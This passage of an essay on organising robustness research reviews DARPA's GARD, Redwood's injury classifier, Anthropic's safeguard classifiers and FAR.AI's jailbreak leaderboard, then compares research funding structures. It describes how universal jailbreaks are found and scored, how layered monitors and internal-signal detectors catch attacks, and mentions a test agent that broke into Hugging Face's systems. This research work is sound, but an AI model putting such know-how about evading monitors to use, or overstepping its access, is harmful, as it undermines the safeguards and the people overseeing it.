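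Both projects also gave engineers the public credit that they often do not get at universities. OpenAI listed its team in alphabetical order, and the BLOOM paper lists the engineering group among its authors. However, making image classifiers robust takes less engineering than building a giant language model. Four people at Lawrence Livermore produced the leading classifier, so a lack of engineers is unlikely to be the main reason for the remaining gap.

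AI agents can now do much of the engineering. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, moved the software project Bun from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Reading that much in 11 days would mean reading more than one line a second for twelve hours a day, so an engineer working at this speed has to rely mostly on automated tests.

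The computer scientist Daniel Lemire expects the same change to make research teams smaller. A professor with a five-year plan used to spend most of a grant on graduate students who carried out the plan. Lemire (2026) argues in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming* that the professor can now give a good plan to an AI system as instructions. He predicts that individuals will make more discoveries, and that access to the best AI will matter far more than having many well-paid students.

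Lemire offers no figures on team size to support this prediction. Lemire also accepts that AI cannot yet do everything on its own, and that the total number of human researchers could grow if demand for research does. Smaller teams would not necessarily make projects cheaper, because one person with excellent agents would still have needed more than a million chip-hours to train BLOOM. Some of the other work on BLOOM depended on people who spoke neglected languages and knew where to find good text in them.

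Rewriting a program is also easier to specify than inventing a defence. Bun already worked, so the engineer could compare the new version with the old one, but nobody has a fully robust image classifier to copy. Agents could still help a great deal with the repetitive work of attacking and repairing defences. A group that uses them for this pays only for computing time and a supervisor, who would need to bring in new attackers regularly. Otherwise the agents could spend months improving a defence against known attacks.

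## Case histories of large efforts on robustness

Several organisations have put money and staff into robustness itself. The American military funded a search for general defences, a non-profit tried to remove almost every failure from one small system, and AI companies built safeguards against a few kinds of serious misuse. The companies have made the most measurable progress, though they also had the narrowest goal.

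### DARPA's search for a general defence

In February 2019 DARPA, the agency behind the speech-recognition programmes, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Existing defences protected models only against attacks that their designers had chosen in advance, and DARPA (2019) wanted "a new generation of defenses". Its example was an altered stop sign that a human driver would still understand but that a machine learning system took for a 45 mph speed limit. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, attackers also needed less and less knowledge of the systems they fooled.

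DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, provided for several awards to teams working on theory and defences and one for testing. This separated the people who built defences from those who judged them, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest for jobs where some tasks are easier to measure than others. Intel led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described their share as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. With several such teams, the programme probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Hava Siegelmann managed it at first. Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, had taken over by the time of an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*.

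GARD's clearest product was a set of testing tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a test bed that runs a defence against known attacks and lets researchers change the conditions to see whether the result holds. Armory relies on an existing software library that GARD expanded and tried to turn into a standard. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed the programme's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA programmes normally run for a fixed term and then hand their results to other parts of the military, so GARD's end does not suggest that DARPA lost patience with it.

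GARD produced no general defence. In the year of the handover, the best public classifier still got about a quarter of the standard test images wrong under attack. GARD had a single goal, a manager, several funded teams and independent testing, so its record is some evidence that ideas are the bottleneck. But it lasted only about five years, while DARPA's work on speech recognition went on for decades, and its teams still belonged to universities and companies, with the usual incentives. Its record is therefore weak evidence about what one full-time team could do over ten years.

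In 2025 DARPA announced a follow-on programme with a more modest aim, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). SABER is building a team to attack the military's own AI systems and find out how vulnerable they are, which the team can do without a new theory of defence.

### Redwood Research and the injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, set a much stricter standard for a much smaller system. It wanted to build a filter for a story-writing program, one that never, as far as anyone could tell, let through a sentence in which a character got hurt. Redwood believed that if the project had worked, it would have been the first demonstration of a neural network avoiding a hard-to-define disaster with extremely high reliability.

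*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. A classifier scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury, and the system discards the sentence if the score is too high. An attacker could write the story in any way, which makes this a harder threat model than one limited to small changes to pixels.

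The team began with about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction and attacked its own classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote adversarial examples by hand. Next, another language model paraphrased these examples to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on the new adversarial examples.

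It then set the cut-off very low, at 0.18%. The final system rejected any sentence that scored higher, including about a quarter of harmless examples. This hardly affected the stories, because the program could propose another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference. A chatbot company could not be so strict, because its customers would not put up with refusals to a quarter of their harmless requests.

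Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It brought no visible gain on ordinary examples, where the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

With so few failures, the test could not have detected a moderate improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs roughly

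n = 3/p

injuries in a row without a miss. For a rate of one in a million, n is three million. Only about 2.4% of the random test examples contained an injury, so people would have had to label more than 120 million of them. Anyone who promises near-zero failures will have the same difficulty, which is why the time an attacker needs is often the more practical measure.

A few months later Redwood said that its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one of its staff had produced a sentence in which a character dies violently, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Redwood thought it had made several avoidable mistakes. It had asked contractors for examples with the lowest possible scores, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. It had also updated the classifier only once during the last round,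 so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of these attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

Critics said that the failure was predictable after nearly a decade of failed defences, and that reading earlier work thoroughly or consulting robustness specialists would have saved time and money. They also objected that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers. One outside commenter thought this kind of training was still underexplored at the time and was glad Redwood had investigated it. Someone who had worked on the project said that a Meta sentiment classifier took about ten minutes to defeat by hand, whereas defeating Redwood's classifier required the tool. Others praised Redwood for publicly correcting its claims.

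Redwood did not obviously lack money. It received $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and another $10 million in 2022. About two thirds of this went to its own work, including other projects. Its research staff varied between six and 15 people, and the paper has 12 authors. Redwood stopped the project because it expected to learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer could check, and because fixing the mistakes would have meant starting almost from scratch.

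The academic explanation for slow progress does not fit this case well. Redwood had little need to publish, yet it dropped the problem after one serious attempt and before trying the fixes it considered most promising. Independence from universities and companies does not guarantee that an organisation will keep pursuing a goal. Redwood thought better execution might have given a better result, so it did not regard the project as proof that the goal was out of reach.

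### Anthropic's safeguard classifiers

Anthropic had a more pressing reason to continue. In a policy it adopted in 2023, it promised to strengthen its protections before releasing any model that could substantially help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. To keep releasing better models, it therefore needed safeguards that worked.

Anthropic's main safeguard was a pair of classifiers, one for what users send and one for what the model writes. Staff first write rules describing what is permitted, such as ordinary chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as producing nerve agents. A language model then generates many examples of each, in different languages and styles, and the classifiers learn from them. The second classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Because the rules are in plain language, Anthropic can change them and train new classifiers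 without retraining the main model.

Anthropic published its first results on using classifiers to block jailbreaks in early 2025. It had offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use one jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. By Anthropic's estimate, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much compute, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the unprotected model gave harmful help 86% of the time and the protected one 4.4%. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

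Anthropic then invited the public to attack the safeguard for a cash prize. In under a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The safeguard was still much better than none.

The next version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, checks requests in stages. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explained the idea. A cheap detector reads the model's internal signals and raises an alarm at the slightest suspicion, so it misses little but is often wrong. A more expensive model then examines only the conversations that set off the alarm. The average cost of checking a conversation is

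c₁ + f · c₂

c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of conversations that go on to the second stage. Suppose the expensive check adds 24% to the cost of running the model, the cheap one adds 0.5%, and 5% of conversations need both. The total is then 1.7%. Anthropic reported that its new system needed a fortieth of the compute of a one-stage version and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it.

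Robustness seems to need this cycle of building, attacking and repairing, and Anthropic has kept it going through several versions. Commercial considerations helped, because refusals annoy customers and compute costs money. These considerations also affect which dangers get the strictest protection. Gleave once asked an Anthropic model how sake ferments, and the system treated this as a biology question and switched to a less capable model. Few customers will leave over such mistakes. In cybersecurity, however, an attacker's code can look much like an ordinary programmer's, and companies earn a lot from coding agents, so they cannot refuse everything that looks suspicious.

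### How long company commitments last

OpenAI made a more general promise and kept it for less time. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured so far. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Robustness was only one part of the plan, which included automated searches for inputs that make a model misbehave.

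Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which was less than a year old. The company said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised share of compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

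The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of its current total will be less than 1% of its total in three years. Outsiders can't easily check whether such a pledge is being kept, so managers can postpone acting on it, particularly if no product depends on the result.

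Anthropic's classifiers have lasted longer, probably because the company releases models that depend on them. The policy behind them is less secure. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, criticised Anthropic for retreating from its commitments to pause in the third version of that policy. It called on the company to reverse the change and "restore credibility". Within a company, a safeguard built into a product may outlast the commitment that led to it, but open-ended robustness research lacks that protection.

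### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, takes on research that is too expensive for universities but not profitable enough for companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* describes its work as running from basic research through large-scale engineering to policy advice. Other organisations usually divide these steps between them. FAR.AI could not afford adversarial training of leading language models, but attacking those models is much cheaper.

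In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' safeguards. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker on the team put together the other 500. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

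Running every attack on every question would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight questions in a field, then on at least 12 of 24. The team tried the remaining attacks on all 72 questions in the field and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the specific information that a harmful answer would need.

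| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 lower limit comes from FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It means an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend at least that much, and might never succeed.

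Grading mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The team compared its automatic graders with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals for Gemini and Grok are probably too low. FAR.AI tests models for some developers, so it has working relationships in the industry it ranks, but it applied the same attacks to all four companies' models.

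The larger limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which learn from each refusal, because these would have cost far more. Zero successes in this test therefore mean a model resists common methods, and FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. Defences have a long history of doing well until someone attacks them properly, so the top two rows are not proof of security.

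All four companies have enormous resources, and the defences that worked are publicly known, so a lack of money or knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Differences within one company also suggest that sustained work on a specific risk matters. An expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four fields. Gleave thinks companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it and because it is easier to say which biological questions are dangerous.

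Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reached a similar conclusion from other tests. Attackers broke every system, but the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. A model's general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in its resistance, and Davies credited the gains to investment in engineering. For this kind of safeguard, what a company chooses to work on appears to matter a great deal. Companies also differ in their staff, customers and models, so the comparison is not an experiment, but a shortage of ideas common to all of them would not easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

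Later tests suggest that the gap may have narrowed. In November 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan used different attacks and a different definition of success from FAR.AI, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

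Tests of refusals can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that also gives credit for answering harmless questions. Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave said that one developer might treat a flaw as an emergency while another replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared scale would let a manager or funder decide which repairs to pay for first.

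### Why Gleave became less pessimistic

Gleave had worked on adversarial robustness for about a decade and for most of that time doubted that anyone would solve the problem. By September 2025 he thought layers of protection could work if companies designed them carefully, though he still found AI systems hard to secure. In the 2026 interview he went further and said defenders now seemed to have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful projects over many exchanges.

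Gleave's main reason is that this is an easier problem than protecting an image classifier. An attacker only has to change one answer to fool a classifier, but to get useful help with a weapon, they need the model to understand the request and cooperate for thousands of words without any monitor flagging it. Gleave said that even a jailbroken model tends to write openly about the harmful plan in its reasoning, where another model can read it. A company can also refuse some borderline requests as a margin of safety.

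Layers multiply this advantage if they fail independently. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers, its chance of getting past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If the layers share the same weakness, the chance could stay near 10%. Gleave warned of this with detectors that read the main model's internal signals, because whatever confuses the model may confuse the detector as well.

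Companies can also respond after an attack. Retraining a separate classifier is much cheaper than retraining the main model, so a company that discovers a jailbreak can soon block it. According to Gleave, a skilled and persistent attacker still needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models, and it may stop working soon after the attacker uses it widely. Anthropic and OpenAI could improve their defences by combining their approaches and making it harder to open new accounts after a ban. He called much of the remaining work "an engineering and business problem".

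This change of mind carries some weight because Gleave had publicly defended a contrary view for years. It is still one specialist's judgement, and it concerns the balance between attackers and defenders, not a finished solution. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the safeguards of leading models "are not robust", because researchers consistently find ways around them. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

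### Protecting a product and solving the general problem

A sceptic could argue that none of this is progress on adversarial robustness. Companies have picked a few misuses, added monitors to their products and made attacks slower, while the underlying models remain as easy to mislead as before. This objection has considerable merit, because most of the new defences depend on the company's control over access. The company can hide the classifier from attackers, watch their attempts, close their accounts and change the system overnight. The usual test of an image classifier gives the defender none of these advantages. When someone alters a stop sign to mislead a driverless car, for example, the company has no account to close and the car must still read the sign.

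The same defences largely disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run it without the monitors. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a leading Chinese open-weight model. It refused almost every harmful request made directly, but the same short addition got harmful help on nearly all of them in the worst case. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, calls the safeguards on such models brittle. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak a leading open-weight model. Someone blocked by Anthropic's classifiers may therefore go to a model without them, if it is capable enough for the purpose.

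Even on the companies' own products, the method works only where people can agree on what to forbid, and many requests are useful to both attackers and defenders. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that after an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help. Better classifiers can reduce such mistakes, but they cannot settle which requests should be answered when the same words could come from an attacker or a defender.

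But the narrower goal may be the more important one. FAR.AI's 2023 essay set the standard that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Making a weapons jailbreak take weeks of expert work is real progress towards that standard, but it falls short while capable models without such protection are freely available. Unlike GARD and Redwood, the companies chose a goal they could reach with existing ideas and then kept repairing the result. Their success is good evidence that sustained, directed work succeeds on that sort of problem, but weak evidence that the same effort would produce a robust image classifier, for which no comparable set of working techniques exists.

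Open-weight models may need a different approach. Gleave is most hopeful about leaving dangerous material out of the data a model first learns from, so that a jailbreak has less to extract. OpenAI has done this for one of its open-weight models, and several groups have found that it helps, but most developers hesitate to experiment with the most expensive stage of training. Gleave estimated that FAR.AI could train a close copy of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000 and a much larger one for about $2 million. Testing the method properly would take many such runs, which most university groups can't afford and most companies have so far not wanted to do.

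## Proposed structures for large research projects

People usually propose new research organisations to fill gaps like this. Their designs differ in who picks the goal, who employs the researchers, how long the money lasts and what happens when it runs out.

### Focused research organisations

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), Rodriques and Marblestone asked the next American administration to create 16 focused research organisations (FROs) in four years, for about $1 billion in all. An FRO is a temporary, independent team that runs like a start-up but works on one scientific or technical problem for the public benefit. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, with a yearly budget roughly ten times that of a typical academic grant.

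Rodriques and Marblestone blame the gap on how people get credit. Universities reward individual achievement, which discourages close teamwork. Companies encourage teamwork but have little reason to make things that everyone can use. A focused research organisation (FRO) pays people to work full-time on one target, so they don't have to publish papers or sell products. Its chief executive hires them from universities and companies, can set pay more freely than a university can, and can move them between tasks.

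The closing date is meant to stop the organisation from taking on new goals to survive, and renewals would be rare. Staff who found something outside the mission would hand it to other researchers. This keeps the team focused on its mission, but it gives up some of the unplanned discoveries that Aghion and colleagues count as a benefit of freedom.

Private donors were the first to try the idea. Convergent Research, a non-profit that Marblestone co-founded in 2021, has helped to start about ten FROs. One of them, E11 Bio, is trying to greatly reduce the cost of mapping the connections in a brain. Another, the Lean FRO, improves a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Few FROs have reached the end of their planned terms. So far, FROs have shown that they can attract donors and good people, but there is much less evidence that they achieve more than the same money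 would elsewhere.

When an FRO closes, someone who has spent six years on shared tools may have few papers and no job to go back to. Rodriques and Marblestone propose helping staff find new work, and expect some FROs to lead to new companies or larger public projects. This is a fairly good answer in machine learning, where companies compete for engineers, but people with good offers may also leave before the work is finished. An FRO could hold back part of their pay until the closing date, though that would make the jobs less attractive.

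Closing the FRO would cause more trouble for robustness than for most subjects, because defences need repairs after their release. The FRO would need to leave behind a small, separately funded maintenance team.

FROs also suit problems that need coordination more than new ideas. Image robustness has the clear target that Rodriques and Marblestone ask for, but nobody knows which method will reach it, so a single team could spend $50 million carefully engineering a method that fails.

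### ARPA-type programmes and prizes

An ARPA-type programme spreads risk over several teams. A manager, usually a scientist or engineer on a contract of a few years, picks a goal, funds outside groups to try different approaches to it, and stops funding those that fall behind. The researchers keep their jobs at universities and companies.

Managers have this power because committees tend to be cautious. In a report to the president, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that officials use review panels to protect themselves from blame, because a failed experiment can bring questions from Congress while mediocre results attract little attention (Kratsios, 2026, *Science*). A manager can choose differently, as ARPA-E's directors did when they favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about.

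The same power makes it easier to commit a whole programme to the wrong goal. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK launched in 2023, had to change course on a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, wanted AI systems for uses such as running a power grid to come with mathematical guarantees. People would write a model of the setting and define which outcomes were unacceptable. An AI system would then propose an action along with a proof that

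P(unacceptable outcome, given the action and the model of the setting) ≤ ε

where ε is a small probability agreed beforehand. A simpler program would check the proof before allowing the action. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the setting, so a proof about a driverless car would be worth little if the model left out altered stop signs.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one new organisation for the machine learning part of the programme. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and put more effort into the mathematical tools, largely because companies' general-purpose models were improving fast enough to do much of the work. The change is the best answer to the worry about wrong goals, because ARIA avoided paying for something that companies were about to provide. But it was hard on the groups that had hoped to compete for the money, and frequent changes of course will make it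 harder to recruit people for long projects.

A sponsor can also offer a prize and let entrants choose their methods. Kratsios considers prizes strongest when the goal is clear but the route is not, which describes image robustness well. A $10 million prize for private spaceflight prompted competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in total. But entrants must fund their work without knowing whether they will win, which favours companies and wealthy universities. The sponsor of a robustness prize would also need to pay in instalments, one for each further year a defence survived attacks, because someone might break the defence a month after a full payment.

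### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share machines that none of them would build alone. People who want a "CERN for AI" mean very different institutions by it. CLAIRE, a network of European researchers, has called since 2018 for an open centre with large shared facilities, mainly so that academics can do work that now requires a company's resources.

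In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed something closer to a leading company's laboratory, at a cost of roughly €30–35 billion over three years. It would be meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign companies and to do safer research. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would give one secure international laboratory the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would ban such work everywhere else. This is meant to end the race between companies, but the countries that are ahead would have to agree to it.

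The European Commission has started on a far smaller scale. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot to bring together computing power, data and researchers for the use of AI in science.

International laboratories are slow to set up. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. Chips that are current when governments sign an agreement could be badly outdated by the time the laboratory opens. Supporters can reply that a computing centre does not need a 27-kilometre tunnel like the collider's, and that a project can begin on existing machines. The project that built the language model BLOOM used a French public supercomputer and took about 18 months, but it was a single project and did not need several governments to agree on budgets, secrecy and a site.

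Scientists in other fields may also object to the expense. In 1993 the United States Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. Some physicists from other specialities had testified against it, arguing that it would take money from research with more immediate benefits.

A laboratory of this size would be excessive for small image classifiers. It could help more with language models by training a large one and keeping fixed versions for outsiders to attack, which Schwinn and colleagues have asked companies to do. It would still have no control over companies' own products, except under a plan like MAGIC.

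### LawZero and other large non-profits

A non-profit can start much sooner than an international laboratory, because it needs only a few donors and a director. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists. Bengio thinks commercial competition pushes companies towards AI agents that pursue goals by themselves. LawZero is trying to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own.

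Scientist AI could be used as a guard for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a set limit. The guard would itself need adversarial robustness, since an attacker who could push the estimate below the limit would get a harmful action approved.

LawZero could end up repeating companies' work with a tiny fraction of their resources. If a researcher costs $350,000 a year, $30 million would pay for 17 researchers for five years and leave nothing for compute. Anthropic already screens its models' answers with separate classifiers, and other companies have similar protections. LawZero's best answer is that companies protect their own products and have little commercial reason to develop an AI without goals. This argument is convincing only while LawZero's method remains clearly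 different from theirs. If companies adopt a similar method, LawZero would probably be more useful as an outside tester.

LawZero has no fixed closing date, so it can keep maintaining what it builds. But its donors or leaders may lose interest. Redwood Research had money and independence, and still stopped working on its injury classifier after one serious attempt.

### Growing a large project from small groups

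Big science, a term the physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised in 1961, often starts with a government's goal, as the atomic bomb project did. Large telescopes and particle colliders more often start with scientists, who agree on what they need and then ask governments to share the cost. Some researchers want AI safety to develop in this bottom-up way. They fear that a government or company would choose a narrow goal too early, leaving the field unprepared for dangers nobody has yet imagined.

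One proposal begins with small collaborations between people from different disciplines. A group might examine one assumption in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A mathematician and an engineer can test the same assumption without agreeing on a general theory. Groups that discovered common problems would then collaborate, share equipment and eventually apply for government funding together. In robustness research, separate groups already share threat models and leaderboards such as RobustBench.

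Such a network may never grow into a large project. Even people who favour this approach doubt that academics will soon organise themselves across disciplines, because each field rewards publication in its own journals and conferences. They can fairly argue that the first collaborations require little and are useful whether or not a larger project follows. Combining the results later is harder. BLOOM's volunteers relied on Hugging Face's staff for this, and a network of professors would probably need paid coordinators as well.

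The table sets out the usual form of each design.

| Structure | Who decides | Who pays | How long it lasts | What staff gain | How it stops | Problem it is meant to cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | A chief executive, within an agreed mission | Donors or a government | Five to seven years | A salary for team results | On a date set at the start | Nobody gets credit for team-built public goods |
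| ARPA-type programme | A programme manager | A government | Usually three to five years | Whatever their home employers reward | The manager ends contracts | Committees fund cautious, scattered work |
| CERN-type laboratory | A council of member states | The member states | Decades | Jobs at a well-equipped laboratory | Members withdraw | The equipment is too expensive for one country |
| Large non-profit | A director and a board | Donors | No fixed term | A salary and a shared cause | Money or interest runs out | Companies neglect unprofitable safety work |
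| Linked small groups | The groups together | Existing grants, later governments | As long as it keeps growing | Papers in their own fields | Groups drift away | Fields work apart or settle on one goal too early |

### What governments adopted in 2025 and 2026

The United States has adopted something close to the FRO. In December 2025 NSF asked for comments on an initiative called Tech Labs, and in May 2026 it launched it as X-Labs, announcing $1.5 billion over ten years. Teams first receive up to $1.5 million for about nine months of preparation. Those that pass a review then get $10–50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible second period on the same terms, according to slides that NSF (2026) presented to applicants. A team funded for the full six years after preparation would receive between about $60 million and $300 million, so the largest X-Labs could cost four times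 as much as the largest FRO that Rodriques and Marblestone had in mind. The X-Labs budget averages $150 million a year, which would support 15 of the smallest labs at once or three of the largest.

NSF chooses the topics, while each team proposes its own mission. By the time the main funding starts, a lab must be able, within terms set by NSF, to hire people, spend money, change its research and license its inventions without asking a parent institution. It should make decisions "in days not weeks". Senior staff normally have to work there full-time. These rules remove much of a university's control, though a university can still host the lab.

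In December 2026 NSF announced that it intended to fund seven teams for the preparatory phase, all developing scientific instruments. One is from Convergent Research and another is from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT team will be a good test of the rules, because it will have to become independent enough of the university to qualify for the main award.

A lab and NSF agree on milestones, and NSF pays only after it has accepted evidence that the lab has met them. In Manso's model, rewards for early success push people towards low-risk methods. NSF has partly allowed for this by letting teams renegotiate milestones and by promising to reward major progress even if teams miss some of them. A new organisation also needs cash before the first payment arrives. If payments came every three months, a lab that spent $10 million a year would need about $2.5 million to cover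 the first three months.

None of the five topics so far is adversarial robustness. The closest is AI for physical systems, which NSF added in September 2026. NSF has since asked for suggestions for more topics, so a robustness lab is possible. However, the rules exclude small improvements to existing technology, projects mainly aimed at building a test bed, and technology that already attracts substantial private investment. A radically new defence for image classifiers might qualify, but re-testing old defences would not qualify on its own, and another safeguard classifier for chatbots probably would not either.

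X-Labs are part of a wider White House plan published in July 2026. Kratsios argues that projects needing tens of millions of dollars, 10 to 100 people and about five years fall into a gap between grants to individual professors and billion-dollar facilities. The plan calls for more FRO-like bodies and ARPA-type programmes, as well as fellowships that researchers can keep if they change institution. It also encourages grants of five years or more, with all the money set aside in the first year.

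*Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026) described the plan as a large transfer away from universities. The accompanying budget instructions required the largest research agencies to submit action plans within 90 days but set no amount for such a transfer, and Congress still has to approve the spending. So far X-Labs account for less than 0.1% of the roughly $200 billion the federal government spends on research and development each year. Much of the money for individual scientists would still be spent at universities, because many of them would choose to work there.

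Political control is a serious concern. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age"* (2026) noted that the same administration had proposed very large cuts to research and had tried to let political appointees end grants awarded on merit. An X-Lab is independent of a university, but NSF chooses its topic and decides whether each milestone counts. Setting aside five years of money at the start would protect researchers from yearly budget disputes, but the instructions also let agencies withdraw and redirect the money after a review. A lab that also had private donors would be safer.

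A critic at Tech Policy Press saw the plan as favouring corporations. As written, the instructions partly guard against this by telling agencies to fund work that industry is unlikely to do and to justify any large expansion of later-stage development. Their priorities for mathematics and computer science include cryptography and algorithms but do not mention adversarial robustness.

The UK has kept its new laboratories inside universities. Two laboratories, led by Oxford and University College London, will share up to £60 million over six years, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. They will also have access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. The original plan was £40 million for one laboratory. If the two split the money equally, each will get up to £30 million, a quarter less than the single laboratory would have had. That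 is at most £5 million a year, near the bottom of the range for an FRO.

University College London's laboratory will design open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware, and Oxford's will study how AI can learn more efficiently. Each has £2 million set aside to hire at least ten doctoral students. Six years of funding and a large computer should ease two of the main limits on academic research. But the scheme changes little about how university research works. The laboratories have broad themes rather than a measurable target, and their students will still need papers to get academic jobs.

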